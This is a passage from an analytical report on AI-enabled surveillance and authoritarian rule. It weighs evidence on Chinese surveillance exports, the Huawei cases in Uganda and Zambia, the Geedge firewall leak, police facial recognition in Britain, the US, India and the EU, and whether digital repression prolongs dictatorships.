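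Their other results fit this reading. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese arms in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in construction and infrastructure did not rise. This suggests that governments were gathering several tools of coercion at once. Imports of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with declines about as large as those for Chinese imports, though the American estimate is much less certain. One would expect larger declines with Chinese imports if Chinese technology were especially damaging to elections.

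In mature democracies, the overall index showed no consistent decline after imports of Chinese surveillance AI. This counts against the idea that the equipment undermines elections in every country that imports it. It doesn't rule out harm in countries with weaker courts and newspapers, where the same cameras might help a ruler extend his control. China's technological rise "may enhance and beget more autocracies abroad," as the paper suggests, but there is better evidence that it strengthens existing autocracies than that it creates new ones.

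Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, came closer to a causal test. They studied Huawei's technology transfers worldwide using generalised synthetic controls. This method uses countries that received no transfer to estimate what would have happened in a recipient country without one, accounting for how that country was changing beforehand. The difference between the estimate and what happened is the effect of the transfer. They examined digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and repression of people for what they posted online, and found that the effect depended on a country's existing political institutions.

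An earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* covered only Africa, which had received nearly half of Huawei's transfers. In the continent's autocracies, which received 81% of the transfers to Africa, they led to more digital surveillance, shutdowns and targeted repression. In its democracies, human rights abuses may have fallen slightly, although that estimate was less reliable.

This is better evidence that the technology has an effect, but it can't entirely rule out the possibility that rulers buy it because they already plan to repress. If a ruler decides to crack down and buys from Huawei at the same time, comparing his country with countries that didn't buy doesn't reliably show what he would have done without the technology. Huawei also sells ordinary phone networks, so the results concern digital technology in general more than AI. Within these limits, they suggest that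 imports help repressive governments repress more, without turning democracies into autocracies.

### Huawei in Uganda and Zambia

Uganda is one of the few places where reporters have traced a surveillance purchase to a ruler's decision. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) investigated the case for the *Wall Street Journal*, using police documents and interviews with senior security officials. According to those officials, President Yoweri Museveni began to see the internet as a political risk around 2012. Before the 2016 election, his security services installed FinFisher, spyware from an Anglo-German company, on the wifi networks of several hotels in Kampala, the capital, to get into the phones of politicians, journalists and activists.

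In spring 2017 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, faced protests over his plan to abolish the presidential age limit. He told his police chief, Kale Kayihura, to ask the Chinese government for help expanding digital surveillance. A Chinese embassy official, Chu Maoming, accompanied a group of Ugandan officers to Beijing and then to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, where executives recommended that they study a surveillance system in Algeria. In May 2018 Museveni signed a $126 million "safe city" contract with Huawei. The wider project included cameras with facial recognition.

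That December, the security services wanted to know what Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become an opposition member of parliament, was planning. He used coded slang on the phone, and a police unit spent days trying and failing to break into his encrypted messages. The officials said that Huawei technicians working in the same offices then broke into them within two days. The police found a list of 11 lawmakers whom Wine intended to bring on stage at a concert. Hundreds of officers converged on the venue and arrested dozens of people, some of whom had not yet arrived.

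This was preventive repression, and it easily passes the intent test because a senior commander had relayed a presidential order to read Wine's messages. It does much worse on the technology test, since the officials described technicians using spyware, not facial recognition or other machine learning. Parkinson and colleagues also found nothing special about Huawei's network that made the operation possible, and by their account Huawei's staff contributed skill.

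Security officials in Zambia named two Huawei experts who had helped find the bloggers behind an opposition news site. The site had repeatedly criticised President Edgar Lungu, whose office ordered a crackdown on such sites in April 2019. The officials said the Huawei staff located the bloggers through their phones and stayed in contact with the police units sent to arrest them.

Huawei denied all of this, telling the *Journal* that it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities" and that an internal investigation had cleared its employees. Its lawyer then sent the newspaper a letter calling the allegations false, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. Both governments also issued denials. Museveni's spokesman, Don Wanyama, asked, "Why spy on Bobi Wine?"

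Zambia's denial is hard to reconcile with its ruling party's earlier public statements. In April 2019 the party posted on Facebook that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down, and its spokesman told the *Journal* that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei against "fake news". The evidence from Uganda depends more on unnamed officials, though reporters saw internal police documents that identified the Huawei engineers. Parkinson and colleagues found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the spying in either country, or that anyone was spying for Beijing.

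### An exported firewall

In September 2025 more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. Fang Binxing, who helped design the Great Firewall, co-founded the company. Lantern (2025), a project that develops tools for getting round censorship, summarises an analysis of the leak by the research group InterSecLab. The analysis covers sales to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country not named in the documents.

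Geedge's main product inspects data as it passes through a country's networks. It can slow or block particular services, including the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to evade censorship, and it can monitor individual mobile phone users. Machine learning helps it recognise types of traffic, but much of the product relies on rules that Geedge adapts to each customer, so it could still do a good deal without AI.

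The leak is much stronger evidence of what Geedge sold than of what its customers' governments would have done without its products. Myanmar's army had already seized power in February 2021, so the new equipment did not make the country a dictatorship, but it could have made the junta's censorship far more effective. Lantern cites measurements showing that Psiphon, a popular tool for evading censorship, barely worked there from June 2024 to March 2025.

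Sandvine, a Canadian company, supplied Pakistan's web monitoring system until it left the country in 2023. Geedge took over and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. By the single-actor test, Sandvine's departure changed little, because a replacement was available.

Geedge also had a European supplier. Thales, a French technology group, confirmed to the investigative outlet Follow the Money that Geedge was a customer. The company insisted that Geedge's software did not need Thales's product to work and that Thales "has nothing to do with the surveillance function", according to the Business & Human Rights Centre (2025). Neither Geedge nor Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, responded when the centre asked them about the system in Myanmar.

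After a sale, Geedge employees manage the system remotely from China and share data about the customer's internet users with students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, according to InterSecLab findings reported in Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). A foreign government that buys the system may therefore be giving the laboratory data that could help improve the system, much as police contracts gave Chinese facial recognition firms useful data.

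A more recent paper on the leaked documents, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), found that Geedge's researchers had explored using language models to combine people's locations, browsing and social ties into profiles. They wanted to predict what "harmful" individuals might do next and with whom. By 2024, the last year in the leak, the researchers were complaining about a shortage of advanced chips and relying more on simpler databases of known facts and connections.

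In a paper published in May 2026, Benson and Goldstein say the system's current capabilities are unclear. The leaked documents show that Geedge was trying to build predictive profiling and that it exports filtering, but not that any foreign customer has received the profiling. The trade study doesn't settle either question because its data end in 2021, before language models were of much use to the police. Models have improved greatly since the documents were written, so a technical obstacle from 2024 offers little reassurance about late 2026.

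### Does China push, or do buyers pull?

Researchers disagree about whether this trade exists mainly because China promotes it or because foreign governments want it. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, attributes it mainly to Chinese promotion. It says many Chinese technology companies perfect their products by helping the Chinese Communist Party control people at home, then seek to export them to young authoritarian states and fragile democracies. FPRI's *Don’t blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021), from another American think tank, calls this view flawed and hypocritical. It argues that Chinese technology giants are more likely exporting their own brand of commercial surveillance, as Western companies do, and that researchers should look for evidence of political misuse country by country.

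Financing is some of the best evidence that China pushes surveillance technology abroad. Feldstein found that Chinese sales pitches often came with cheap loans, and that countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not otherwise have got the technology. China's state-owned Export-Import Bank paid for most of a $440 million project in Zambia that Huawei has led since 2016. But Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were not clearly more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. And Standard Chartered, a British bank, provided $104 million of the $126 million for Uganda's safe city contract.

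The motives of Chinese companies are harder to establish. When the *Journal* briefed Feldstein on its findings in Uganda and Zambia for its August 2019 article, he said they suggested that the companies were pushing a particular surveillance agenda and not just making money. The meetings in Shenzhen partly support him, but Museveni had sent his police chief to ask for help before they took place, and his security services already had spyware from elsewhere. In the index, published the following month, Feldstein cited the *Journal*'s findings but still called the question of intent "perplexing". An official at Thailand's interior ministry had said that China "doesn’t give AI" and that "Thais have to ask", which suggests that the demand came from Thailand.

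Greitens argues that push and pull both matter, and her Philippine example shows how they can combine. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a network of 12,000 cameras for public safety. The Philippine government wanted to cut crime by 15% and police response times by 25%. A loan from China's Export-Import Bank was to cover about 94% of the cost. Philippine legislators then objected that Huawei might have to hand data to Beijing, and the interior secretary, Eduardo Año, promised that Filipinos would manage the project and all its data.

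A government that installs cameras to reduce crime may later use them for other purposes. Greitens points out that better surveillance may make a city safer while also helping police target the opposition, and that in 2020 there was almost no rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China. The intent test is therefore much harder to apply to a crime-fighting system than to the order against Bobi Wine.

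Buyers can also choose among sellers. In Saudi Arabia, Feldstein found Huawei helping to build safe cities, the British arms company BAE selling mass surveillance systems, Japan's NEC selling facial recognition cameras and Google setting up cloud servers. Uganda's security services had Anglo-German spyware before they turned to Huawei, and five Israeli government technicians had trained them to use another spyware product. One Ugandan official complained that the Israeli course was short and less sophisticated than the Chinese training. If Huawei had refused to help, Museveni might have got worse service for a while, but he would still have had other companies to turn to.

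## What happened when democracies deployed facial recognition and similar tools?

Democracies buy much of the same equipment as autocracies, and the trade study found no consistent decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that imported Chinese systems. But a country can hold fair elections while its police scan the faces of protesters, so how officials use the equipment and who can stop them also matter.

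*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that only policy and budgets now limit mass surveillance. Ball is a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, which was then collecting far more data than it could analyse. London also filled with cameras whose recordings hardly anyone watched. This inability to review everything protected people by accident, and AI is removing that protection. If Ball is right, courts, voters and reporters now have to impose the limits that once came from high costs.

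### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues chose their six systems by four criteria: credible evidence of machine learning or similar statistical methods, use in surveillance, predictive policing or information control, a spread of political regimes, and enough public information in English to trace each system's history. The six were Lavender, the IJOP, British facial recognition vans, Sfera (the Moscow metro's payment system), Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, and SlimmeCheck, software that Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud.

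They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern of that kind.

Flock's cameras, the British vans, the IJOP and Sfera all connect to other large databases. Human checks were weak in democracies too. American officers must log a reason when they search Flock's records, but the reasons are often too vague to audit. The law had gaps in both democracies and autocracies. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services, and British police worked under a patchwork of recommendations. Xinjiang's authorities singled out Uyghurs deliberately. Amsterdam did not intend to single out people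 without Dutch citizenship, but SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged them more often than others.

Flock is the most fragmented of the six systems. It has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data they collect. Private owners get no legal training and generally face weaker oversight than police. When they share data informally, federal agencies can get around state laws on number-plate records. Flock cannot detect abuse by its users, and no single official can shut the network down. Sania and colleagues conclude that fragmented systems can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for them.

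Fragmentation also gives opponents many places to object. In October 2026 the head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the surveillance news digest Crow's Nest. Police in Plymouth unplugged theirs after a council vote, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). But one county's withdrawal changes little, because residents still pass other people's cameras when they drive elsewhere. By the single-actor test, that points to a structural cause. Objectors may also attract police attention, since an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told police to monitor people who opposed Flock.

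Six hand-picked cases can show that a feature exists in democracies, but not how common it is. The method also records whether a feature is present, not how much harm it does. British vans and the IJOP both count as having "widespread data integration", although the IJOP pools far more kinds of personal data. Sania and colleagues left features that restrain authoritarian practices for later research, so their comparison omits much of what might distinguish a democracy. They also included no fragile or backsliding democracy, the kind that worried Feldstein most.

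Lavender is an awkward example of a tool used in a democracy because the Gazans it marked as targets could not vote in Israel's competitive elections.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Police in Britain were using live facial recognition by 2017, when they tried it at the Champions League football final in Cardiff. The software wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals, according to a BBC report that Sania and colleagues cite. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test showed that the software had become much more accurate.

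No British law deals specifically with police facial recognition, so forces have written their own policies under more general laws. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, says it uses the technology to find wanted or missing people and protect the public. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tested cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Bedfordshire's police made more than 100 arrests using facial recognition in roughly a year, according to Roffe's *Over 100 arrested since Live Facial Recognition rollout by Bedfordshire Police* (2026).

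The arrest figures don't show how many people the software wrongly flagged. At the laboratory's highest estimate of the false alert rate, 1 in 6,000, the Croydon cameras would have produced about 78 false alerts, and not all of them would have led to a stop. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on the length of the watchlist and the threshold the police chose.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a British government announcement, reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. It is hard to tell how much facial recognition contributed without figures for similar areas that had no cameras. The arrests made with the system are better evidence that it works, since those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap.

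Police also use the cameras to look for people who are not wanted for arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 had presumably done nothing that day to justify an arrest. Many people would support these checks, but the checks show how a cheap system can make it worthwhile for police to monitor more people, as in the earlier example of the ruler and the citizen.

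The Home Office also says a public consultation found strong support for the technology and a wish for stronger safeguards, but it gives no percentages. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so even a large majority would be weaker evidence of public support than a representative poll.

In February 2024, a facial recognition camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 facial recognition policy in court.

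They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put cameras and whom to look for. An earlier ruling against South Wales Police had criticised a policy for the same reason. In April 2026 two judges dismissed the new claim. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the London policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those for major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Before each deployment, police must consider whether the cameras might discourage lawful protest. The judges thought these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

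The ruling is narrower than a general approval of facial recognition. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the High Court refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked. It also gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because she had acted as an advocate. In a legal commentary, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thought the challenge left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was expected.

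In June the Metropolitan Police announced that it would install dozens of fixed facial recognition cameras in central London by the end of 2026. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that they will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. Within a few days, they could scan more people than the Croydon cameras did in six months. Liberty, a civil liberties group, called for police to pause their use of the technology until a law was in place. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales.

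In November the government promised a law and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. Police would be allowed to use it only when they believed wanted people could be in the area. How much this restricts them will depend on the wording, because with thousands of names on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe that someone on it might walk down almost any busy street.

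### Face scans by US immigration agents

American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they meet and search for their faces in several government databases. They don't have to set up a camera or draw up a watchlist first. Agents used the app in Minnesota in early 2026 during Operation Metro Surge, a Department of Homeland Security campaign to enforce immigration law. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article, describes facial recognition as integral to the campaign.

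The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but this figure doesn't show how many began with a face scan. The department also sent thousands of agents, and many residents stayed at home for weeks because they feared the agents' use of force. Much of the harm would therefore have happened without the app. As in Xinjiang, the government used software to supplement a very large workforce rather than replace it.

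Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency in charge of most deportations, wants many more officers to have such a tool. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than 1,000 agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by facial recognition. A local force could then help with immigration enforcement at little extra cost. Its city council might object, but one city's refusal would have little effect on the national system if other forces accepted the app.

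People who monitor ICE may also end up in its records. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court documents from a lawsuit in Maine involving such observers, which show how ICE's data on people can reach border screening systems. Palantir supplies ICE with case management software. Keeping records on observers is closer to surveillance of dissent than searching for someone who has overstayed a visa, but a route between two databases doesn't prove that officials used it to punish the observers.

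No American court appears to have ruled on whether agents may use Mobile Fortify in this way. British judges could examine a published policy that named three permitted situations. American agents can use the app whenever they meet someone on the street, so its use is harder for outsiders to observe and for a court to review in advance.

The United States also uses AI to watch its border. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Customs and Border Protection runs at least 350 towers whose cameras recognise people, animals and vehicles. More than a million people, mostly in Mexico, live within view of the towers. Anduril, which makes them, may use their data to train its models, much as Chinese firms could learn from police data.

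### Cameras at protests in Delhi

In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, after officials voided the results of India's medical entrance test over a leaked exam paper. The movement called itself the Cockroach Janta Party. *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) traces the name to a remark by India's chief justice that compared unemployed young people to cockroaches.

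Delhi Police, which answers to the national government, set up four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the CJP protest site. Officials said they wanted to stop people with criminal backgrounds from exploiting the protest (Mehrotra, 2026, *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*). Inzamam and Kar also saw drones, a surveillance tower and a police van with eight cameras that matched faces to police databases in real time.

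The police defended this surveillance in India's Supreme Court in August. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, they said that from 20 to 26 July the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. They also said it covered only people accused of serious offences and did not create profiles of everyone present.

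This defence leaves two problems. A camera has to scan everybody's face to find those on the list, so peaceful protesters lose some anonymity even if the software deletes their data at once. And a person accused of an offence may be innocent. In a country where police often open cases against protesters, a list of accused people could include many who were accused mainly because of an earlier protest. The police figures do not show how many of the 2,873 were wanted at the time or what officers did after identifying them.

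Police also reportedly stopped people before they reached the protest. Citing an article, Anna reports that Indian police used facial recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to rallies. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who attended regularly, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw police detain students at a metro station. He said police recognised them from footage by details such as their bags or masks. Officers could do that without facial recognition, so his account is better evidence of preventive repression than of AI's role in it.

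The closest comparison is Moscow, where police had detained 141 residents by 2022 for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, according to the monitoring group that Sania and colleagues cite. The evidence from Delhi is thinner and more recent, and Indian protesters could at least challenge the police in the Supreme Court and the Delhi High Court. The police did not abandon the technology despite these challenges, and in October they were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras (McConvey, 2026, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*).

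Observers disagree about whether India is still a democracy. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates democracies, downgraded it to an electoral autocracy in 2021. By V-Dem's ratings, India had become less democratic well before the cameras arrived at Jantar Mantar in 2026, so the cameras cannot have caused that earlier decline.

### What the law forbids in the EU and permits in Brazil

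The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

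A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and stop if they don't get it. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed laws to allow them. These rules have applied since February 2025. The Act does not cover systems used solely for national security.

Police in the EU would struggle to justify some British practices under these rules. Stopping registered sex offenders at a carnival to check that they are complying with court orders doesn't obviously fit any of the three purposes. A general watchlist that included people wanted for minor offences wouldn't obviously fit them either.

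The ban covers only live identification. The Act classes police searches of recordings as "high-risk", a category with looser rules that were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules.

After protests in France turned into riots and looting in October 2026, police used footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest. They also collected videos from social media and followed looters from one street camera to the next, sometimes all the way home. The justice minister said investigators were using facial recognition to compare social media images with the national criminal database. Looting is a crime in any democracy, and tracking down looters looks much more like ordinary detective work than arresting students on their way to a rally does. But police can use the same method to identify peaceful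 marchers from recordings, and a ban on live scanning doesn't prevent that.

Hungary's parliament came closer to that use in March 2025, when Viktor Orbán was prime minister. It restricted Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events. This easily passes the intent test, because the legislators adopted facial recognition to enforce a ban on assembly. Despite the threat of identification, a record crowd joined Budapest's Pride march that June.

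Brazil has taken the opposite approach to the EU. Its general data protection law leaves room for facial recognition in public safety, national defence, state security and criminal investigations. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024) examines whether these permissions are justified and finds deficiencies in the existing rules. Russia's biometric law has a similar exemption for the police. The exemption may do less damage in Brazil, where courts and newspapers are more independent, but someone wrongly identified by police there can't rely on data protection law as a bank or shop customer could.

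### Have democracies slid, resisted or diverged?

Police in nearly all these countries are using more AI surveillance than before. This fits a structural explanation, since their governments differ widely in politics but face some of the same incentives. The head of London's Metropolitan Police wants more facial recognition and AI analysis of camera footage at a time of tight budgets, and a successor with the same budget would probably want them too.

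Democracies vary much more in how they use these tools against dissent. British police must consider the effect on protest before they deploy cameras, while Delhi Police put cameras at the entrance to a protest. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) focuses more on what democracies and autocracies have in common. It says both use surveillance in ways that erode human rights, and that this has a "chilling effect", meaning people hold back from lawful activity for fear of the consequences.

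Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, so it has reason to look for harmful cases. It also defines authoritarian use very broadly, and its definition can include making the surveillance of communities seem normal. A British police van and the arrests in Moscow might both qualify, even though the consequences for the people scanned are very different. Its earlier report, *Protest surveillance into court*, found more specifically that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have used material from protest surveillance as evidence against activists and protesters. People may therefore have reason to worry about being filmed even if nobody stops them that day.

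The chilling effect is difficult to measure. Tharien told reporters that he "always felt watched", yet he kept going to the protests, as did thousands of others. Reporters at a protest can't interview the people who stayed away. A better test would compare turnout at similar protests with and without cameras, or ask a representative sample whether the cameras had changed their plans. The size of the crowds in Delhi and Budapest suggests that facial recognition does not reliably deter a large, angry movement. It may still deter people with more to lose, such as immigrants who fear deportation.

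Some of democracies' harshest uses of these tools affect people who can't vote in those countries. The Gazans whom Lavender marked had no vote in Israel. Most of the migrants whom ICE wants to find can't vote in the United States, nor can most of the Mexicans who live within view of American surveillance towers. Elections give politicians less reason to protect these groups. Courts can still protect them in principle, but only if someone brings a case and there is a legal rule to apply.

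The evidence therefore points more to divergence than to a general slide into authoritarian rule. Britain's courts and press still work, which is roughly what Wright and Feldstein expected of a mature democracy. But a few years' experience isn't enough to dismiss Dafoe's warning. A future government would inherit the cameras and any rules Parliament had made for them, and it could change the rules much faster than its predecessors installed the cameras.

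Stopping a system is easier before police or officials depend on it. Amsterdam piloted SlimmeCheck and abandoned it after audits found bias and the software performed worse than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. In Britain, police have used live facial recognition for about nine years, and the government is only now preparing a law specifically for it.

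## Has AI surveillance made authoritarian governments last longer?

Studies that measure unrest can't show whether surveillance keeps authoritarian governments in power, because fewer protests don't necessarily mean longer rule. *AI-tocracy*, for instance, covered only places that the Communist Party governed throughout, so it had no fallen government for comparison. Carter and Carter measured how much governments that bought from Huawei repressed people, not how long they ruled. A test of survival needs to cover many dictatorships, including some that lost power.

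### Digital repression and the fall of dictatorships

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright (2020) ran such a test on dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. Their index of digital repression combines country experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled alternatives to social media. A second index, of each government's technical capacity, let them account for differences in what governments were able to do.

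They had reason to think that preventing protest would help a dictatorship survive. Protests had become a bigger threat than coups, as Feldstein had also found. From 2001 to 2017, protests ended about 23% of the dictatorships that fell, and coups ended about 9%.

Digital repression seems to reduce protest. When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing any protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. The main example is Cambodia, where the government responded to a disputed election in 2013 by temporarily blocking Facebook, shutting internet cafés in one province and creating a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force, so we can't tell from the Cambodian figures alone how much the digital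 measures contributed.

In dictatorships, increases in digital repression coincided with increases in torture and political killings. Dragu and Lupu's point that preventive repression tends to be less violent may hold in some places, but it was not the general pattern among these dictatorships. Frantz and colleagues suggest that digital tools make violence easier to target by helping governments find their opponents. In Egypt, the authorities reportedly used spyware on dissidents' phones to choose whom to arrest, and detained at least 33 opposition figures.

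The results on survival are much weaker. During the period, 41 dictatorships collapsed, not counting those overthrown by foreign armies, and the average risk of collapse was about 3.7% a year. When Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships with one another, a score one point higher was associated with an annual risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. That would be a large effect if it were real. A dictatorship with a constant annual risk of 3.7% has a 31% chance of falling within ten years, compared with 22% if the risk is 2.4%. But two other standard statistical methods gave no significant result.

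They then compared each dictatorship with itself over time to see whether its risk of collapse fell after it became more digitally repressive. The effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

One explanation is that durable governments buy more surveillance and censorship technology. A ruling party with loyal security services and plenty of money can afford an elaborate censorship system, and would probably have lasted anyway. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income and for whether a party or a military officer led the government, but nobody can measure everything that makes a government secure. When they compared each dictatorship with itself over time, which removes the effect of whatever stays constant about it, the apparent benefit nearly vanished, as one would expect if the governments were already durable before they bought the technology.

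Digital repression could still help governments survive, despite the lack of a measured effect. Governments may repress more when they are in danger, as Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. This could hide a real benefit, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, even if the medicine works. Even a fairly large effect would also be hard to detect with only 41 collapses to study.

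The index doesn't measure AI either. A government can shut down the internet without machine learning, and the data end in 2017, before many governments had much facial recognition. Tunisia's old government had the third-highest average score of all the dictatorships, above China's, and protesters toppled it in 2011. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) covers 2004 to 2024. Repeating the survival test with these newer figures would help, although they also measure digital repression in general.

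An average across all dictatorships might also hide differences between old and new ones. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local officials before it added software. A government without such a network can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. Their argument is plausible, but the best trade data don't clearly support it, because weak democracies that bought Chinese systems may already have been tightening control.

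### Why the global trend doesn't settle the matter

Authoritarian rule has spread. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses V-Dem's ratings, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) found that political rights and civil liberties worsened in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35.

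These figures measure how many people live under authoritarian rule, not how long authoritarian governments last. They can also change a great deal when V-Dem reclassifies one large country. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so downgrading it accounts for much of the increase since 2005.

The timing of the global decline in democracy doesn't clearly suggest that AI caused it. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy peaked in 2012, about when image recognition began to improve quickly. But the average peaked in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies, both well before police could buy good facial recognition.

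The decline in democracy also has many other causes. Freedom House attributes it mainly to coups, armed conflict, elected leaders' attacks on institutions and harsher repression by authoritarian governments. AI surveillance might contribute to the repression, but it has little to do with most coups. Nord and colleagues list Britain and the United States among 44 countries that are becoming less democratic, and police in both use facial recognition. But the worst decline in the United States was in the legislature's ability to constrain the president, which can happen without facial recognition. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues give many examples of AI strengthening governments at citizens' expense, but take no position on whether machine learning has been a central cause of the wider trend. That caution is right, because separating AI's effect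 from that of other causes would require comparing similar countries with and without these systems.

Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026) notes that two long-ruling autocrats, Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and Iran's Ali Khamenei, were removed from power. Iran had faced mass demonstrations and then American and Israeli military strikes, so nobody can tell how its government would have done against the protesters alone. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Iran imposed the longest national internet shutdown ever recorded in Freedom House's annual survey. Fear of foreign attack may partly explain the shutdown, but the shutdown also suggests that officials did not trust surveillance to contain the unrest, since disconnecting people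 cuts off much of the data that surveillance relies on.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) offer a reason why AI might not make rulers much safer. Software that predicts who will cause trouble produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before police act. As in face matching, a lower threshold means more errors of one kind and a higher threshold more of the other. If it is low, police harass more harmless people, who may turn against the government. If it is high, police miss more opponents, who may bring the government down. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better engineering cannot remove it.

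An invented example shows why the numbers can be so bad. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are organising opposition. Police can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged | Organisers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of organisers, with false alarms for 1% of others | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
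| Catches 50% of organisers, with false alarms for 0.1% of others | 50 | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |

The first setting catches 40 more organisers than the second but flags about 9,000 more harmless people, or 225 for each extra organiser. Even with the second setting, about 19 out of 20 people flagged are harmless. The software is fairly accurate at both settings, but organisers are so rare that a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than real ones.

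Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials in China tend to set the threshold too low because Beijing judges them on whether they prevent protests and petitions. When the resulting repression causes a backlash, Beijing steps in and loosens control until the next sensitive moment. They call this cycle "threshold whiplash". People also adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, which makes old settings less useful.

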